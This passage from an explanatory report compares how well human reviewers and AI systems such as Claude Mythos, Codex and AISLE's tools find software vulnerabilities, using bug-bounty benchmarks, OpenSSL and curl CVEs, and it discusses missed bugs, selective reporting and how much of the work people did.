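Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small but complete web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (which makes a visitor's browser send a request that the visitor didn't intend). No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers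 who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so people also face a trade-off between recall and precision.

These experiments are better evidence about ordinary developers than about professional auditors. Only one of Braz and colleagues' participants listed their job as penetration tester (someone hired to attack a system to test it), and one was a bug bounty hunter. Specialists with several days would probably have done better.

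The 65% for SQL injection is not directly comparable with the 95% that general-purpose models achieved in RealVuln, because the code, the programming language and the instructions were all different. A direct comparison would give people and models the same code, the same question and a comparable amount of time. The holiday program is no longer a good choice for this. Braz and colleagues' paper explains both of its flaws and has been online since 2021, so a model may have memorised the answers.

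### What companies paid for human findings

Bug bounty programmes offer another way to value human work, since organisations pay outsiders who report genuine vulnerabilities in their software. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, turned 40 such reports from 25 open-source systems into tests for AI agents. The original rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485.

An agent can face three tasks. In "Detect", it has to find a vulnerability and demonstrate it on a running copy of the system. It earns credit if the demonstration works on the current version and fails on at least one repaired version, or if the demonstration breaks one of the system's health checks. In "Exploit", it receives a description of the flaw and only has to demonstrate the flaw. In "Patch", it has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else. One of the bugs, in an AI development platform called Lunary, let one user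 delete another user's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission.

OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the bugs but could demonstrate only 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and could demonstrate 57.5%. The researchers' own agents had more similar scores on the two tasks, repairing 45% to 60% of the bugs and demonstrating 40% to 67.5%. All of these agents date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Neither score measures whether an agent could have found the bug without help, as the bounty hunters did.

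The payments show what each finding was worth to the organisation that bought it, not how well human auditors perform. Nobody recorded how many people had searched the same code and found nothing, or how long the successful ones took. Zhang and colleagues chose only bugs that people had already found, so an agent that detects half of the 40 isn't necessarily half as good as a bounty hunter. Adding up dollars also gives a few tasks most of the weight, since the largest reward is about 3,000 times the smallest.

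Airbnb's private collection has the same limit, because people had already confirmed its bugs. HoF-Bench would instead put human reviewers at a disadvantage, because an AI system found all of its bugs.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody knew about

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. When a model finds one, there is normally no advisory, fix commit or benchmark label it could have seen in training, so researchers don't have to rely on a training cutoff to rule out memorization. The maintainers also check the report against the code rather than a list of known flaws, so a real but unrecorded flaw counts as a success.

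A model that finds a new vulnerability cannot have memorised the answer, but it may still rely heavily on what it remembers of the project and its earlier vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes from a report in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos searched curl, a widely used data transfer program, for variants of the past CVEs on curl's own list. Stenberg adds that he has not seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of known kinds. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he describes people feeding each new set of curl CVEs to their models to find similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

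Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days on its own in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Anthropic had also measured the model's abilities this way. The company at first gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

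In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting one. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For discovery, it relied on results from actual use because it knew of no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that still left the best models much room to improve.

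Across 21 organisations, the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had matched a year of penetration testing in under three weeks.

Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding bugs on the same budget. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and a large increase in searching would have found more bugs even without a better model. AISLE, the company behind HoF-Bench, had also reported that small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, but those models were given the relevant code already isolated, which made the task easier than finding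 the vulnerabilities.

Mozilla's judgement is an expert opinion, and Palo Alto Networks compared three weeks of heavily funded AI use with its usual amount of testing. Neither result shows what elite researchers would have found in the same code with the same money. But both results make it hard to argue that models find vulnerabilities only in code that nobody has examined carefully.

### AISLE's discoveries in OpenSSL

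AISLE has found vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily reviewed software there is. By July 2026 the company counted 287 CVEs in 78 projects, 134 of them rated high or critical, according to Simecek and colleagues. Stanislav Fort, who works for AISLE, describes its best-known result before the summer in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had just announced 12 vulnerabilities, and AISLE had reported all of them.

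The total in "12 of 12" is the number of vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on that occasion, not the number in its code, so the figure does not measure recall. A company that reported a single bug when nobody else reported any would have found "1 of 1". More importantly, the 12 bugs had survived years of expert review and automated testing. This is strong evidence that AISLE's system, with whatever help its staff gave it, could find flaws that skilled people had missed.

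### Six curl vulnerabilities after an empty list

The curl project provides a closer comparison, because several AI systems have searched the same code and the same small team has judged their reports. Stenberg says that tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs, in the eight to ten months before May 2026. The May scan with Mythos added only one more CVE, of low severity.

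On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find no more, and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then searched the code again. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that curl had received 29 reports from AISLE by the next day and accepted six vulnerabilities within days. These six were among the ten that curl announced on 2 September in Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*.

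curl's *CVE-2026-80229* (2026), *CVE-2026-80230* (2026) and *CVE-2026-80231* (2026) confirm that the bugs were real. Each advisory gives the severity as low, the date of the report as 24 August and the reporter as "Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)". Fort says AISLE's autonomous AI system found the bugs. The credit names the person who submitted the report, so it doesn't show whether a human or an AI system found them.

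CVE-2026-80229 gives an idea of what the system had to notice. After a transfer, curl can keep the connection open for a later transfer to reuse. In some set-ups that use OpenSSL, the order of events was this:

```
transfer A opens a connection
    the connection uses encryption data that belongs to A
transfer A ends, and curl releases A's data
the connection stays open and still refers to that data
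later activity on the connection uses the released memory
```

Each step is reasonable by itself, so a reviewer can find the flaw only by noticing that the connection can outlive the transfer that owns its data. The other five vulnerabilities concern checks on servers' certificates and keys, the reuse of connections, and rules for cookies. Finding flaws like these generally requires knowing what the code is supposed to do, because they don't share a single dangerous-looking operation.

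Fort calls the result "six to zero", which makes the comparison look more equal than it was. Maintainers had already fixed what the other tools had found, so the bugs left in the code that AISLE searched were, almost by definition, ones those tools had missed. A fair contest would run every tool on the same old version of curl and count all their finds. AISLE had also searched curl before, so its own earlier finds were gone too. But the company says it made important improvements to its product in late summer, and a newer system has an advantage on code that older systems have already searched.

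The table places the August result in chronological order but leaves out other people who reported vulnerabilities to curl during the same period. The figures for autumn 2025 and June come from AISLE (2026), those for October from AISLE's account of its work with curl, and those for September and November from daniel.haxx.se.

| Date | Who or what searched | Vulnerabilities accepted |
|---|---|---|
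| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | 5 |
| May 2026 | Mythos | 1 |
| June 2026 release | AISLE | 6 |
| By 24 August 2026 | Mythos, Codex Security, ZeroPath | nothing further to report |
| 24–27 August 2026 | AISLE | 6 |
| 15 September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS Scanner | 1 |
| October 2026 release | AISLE | 18 |
| November 2026 | OSS Scanner | 5 |

The single vulnerability from September, another use-after-free, was the most serious in the table. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have used it to run its own code on the victim's computer. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, writes that curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, and that the project brought its next release forward because of this one. All six from August were of low severity, so although AISLE leads six to one by number of CVEs, the September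 finding may well have been more valuable to curl's users.

### Missed bugs

A list of the vulnerabilities a searcher found does not show how many it missed, but later discoveries can reveal some of them. According to the Mythos report from May, the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl. However, CVE-2026-80229 is a memory-safety vulnerability that affected every main release from 8.14.0 to 8.21.0. The scan took place while 8.21.0 was still in preparation, so the code Mythos searched contained the flaw.

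CVE-2026-80231 dates back to curl 7.71.0 and CVE-2026-80230 to 7.45.0. Mythos missed both in May, and neither AISLE's earlier searches nor the human reviewers and auditors who had worked on curl over the years had led to a report of either one. Nobody had reported any of these three bugs until August.

An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe, and equally weak evidence that the tool has found everything it can. Three weeks after Mythos reported no further flaws, a researcher at the same company found the high-severity flaw with another Anthropic tool. It is unknown whether the model, the instructions or the researcher made the difference.

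Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is easier to calculate than recall, but the figures for curl are uncertain. AISLE says that of its 29 reports in August, six were vulnerabilities, one was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs. That would make its precision 21% for vulnerabilities and 97% for bugs of any kind, compared with 11% and 91% for OSS Scanner's batch in November. However, the later batch may have faced a stricter test, because curl's requirements were rising. The six vulnerabilities also may not all have been among the 29 reports, because by Fort's account AISLE reported three of them on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had posted the count of 29.

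### Which results become public

Companies choose which discoveries to announce. AISLE's total of 287 CVEs is large, but it does not show how many projects the company searched without success or how much each search cost. The projects in its announcements may be the ones where its system works best. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same incentive to publicise good results.

The empty lists from August are unusual because curl's maintainer published them, not a company selling a scanner. Without Stenberg's post, the public record would contain AISLE's six vulnerabilities but not the searches that found nothing. Still, this evidence comes from one project. Fort quotes a Linux maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, as saying he was seeing the same from AISLE there, but the quote gives his impression rather than a count.

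Comparisons can also be selective in what they count. AISLE compares the 17 CVEs it had found in curl by early September with the one from Mythos. AISLE's 17 came from several searches over about a year, while Mythos's came from a single scan.

### How much of the work people did

The model is only one part of each of these systems, and people took part in most of the work. The Mythos report on curl describes its method as "hand-driven analysis" in which several copies of the model read files in parallel. Stenberg never received access to Mythos, so someone who had access ran the scan. In his post about AISLE's audit, on daniel.haxx.se, he writes that several AISLE engineers had spent a lot of time and energy on curl, and he praises findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Fort calls the system autonomous. Both descriptions may be accurate if the system proposes flaws by itself and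 people then choose and check the reports, but nobody outside AISLE can tell how many weak findings its staff removed first.

If a person decides where to look, discards the false alarms and writes the final explanation, the published result measures the person and the model together, not the model's understanding alone. Early users of Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 described similar human involvement in the spring. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct such models and check their findings.

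A benchmark can hold the human contribution constant by giving every model the same instructions and accepting its reports unedited. Real discoveries rarely come with such controls, and human auditing is also changing. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that curl has received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all of which involved AI to some extent. New CVEs in curl therefore no longer show what human auditors find without a model's help.
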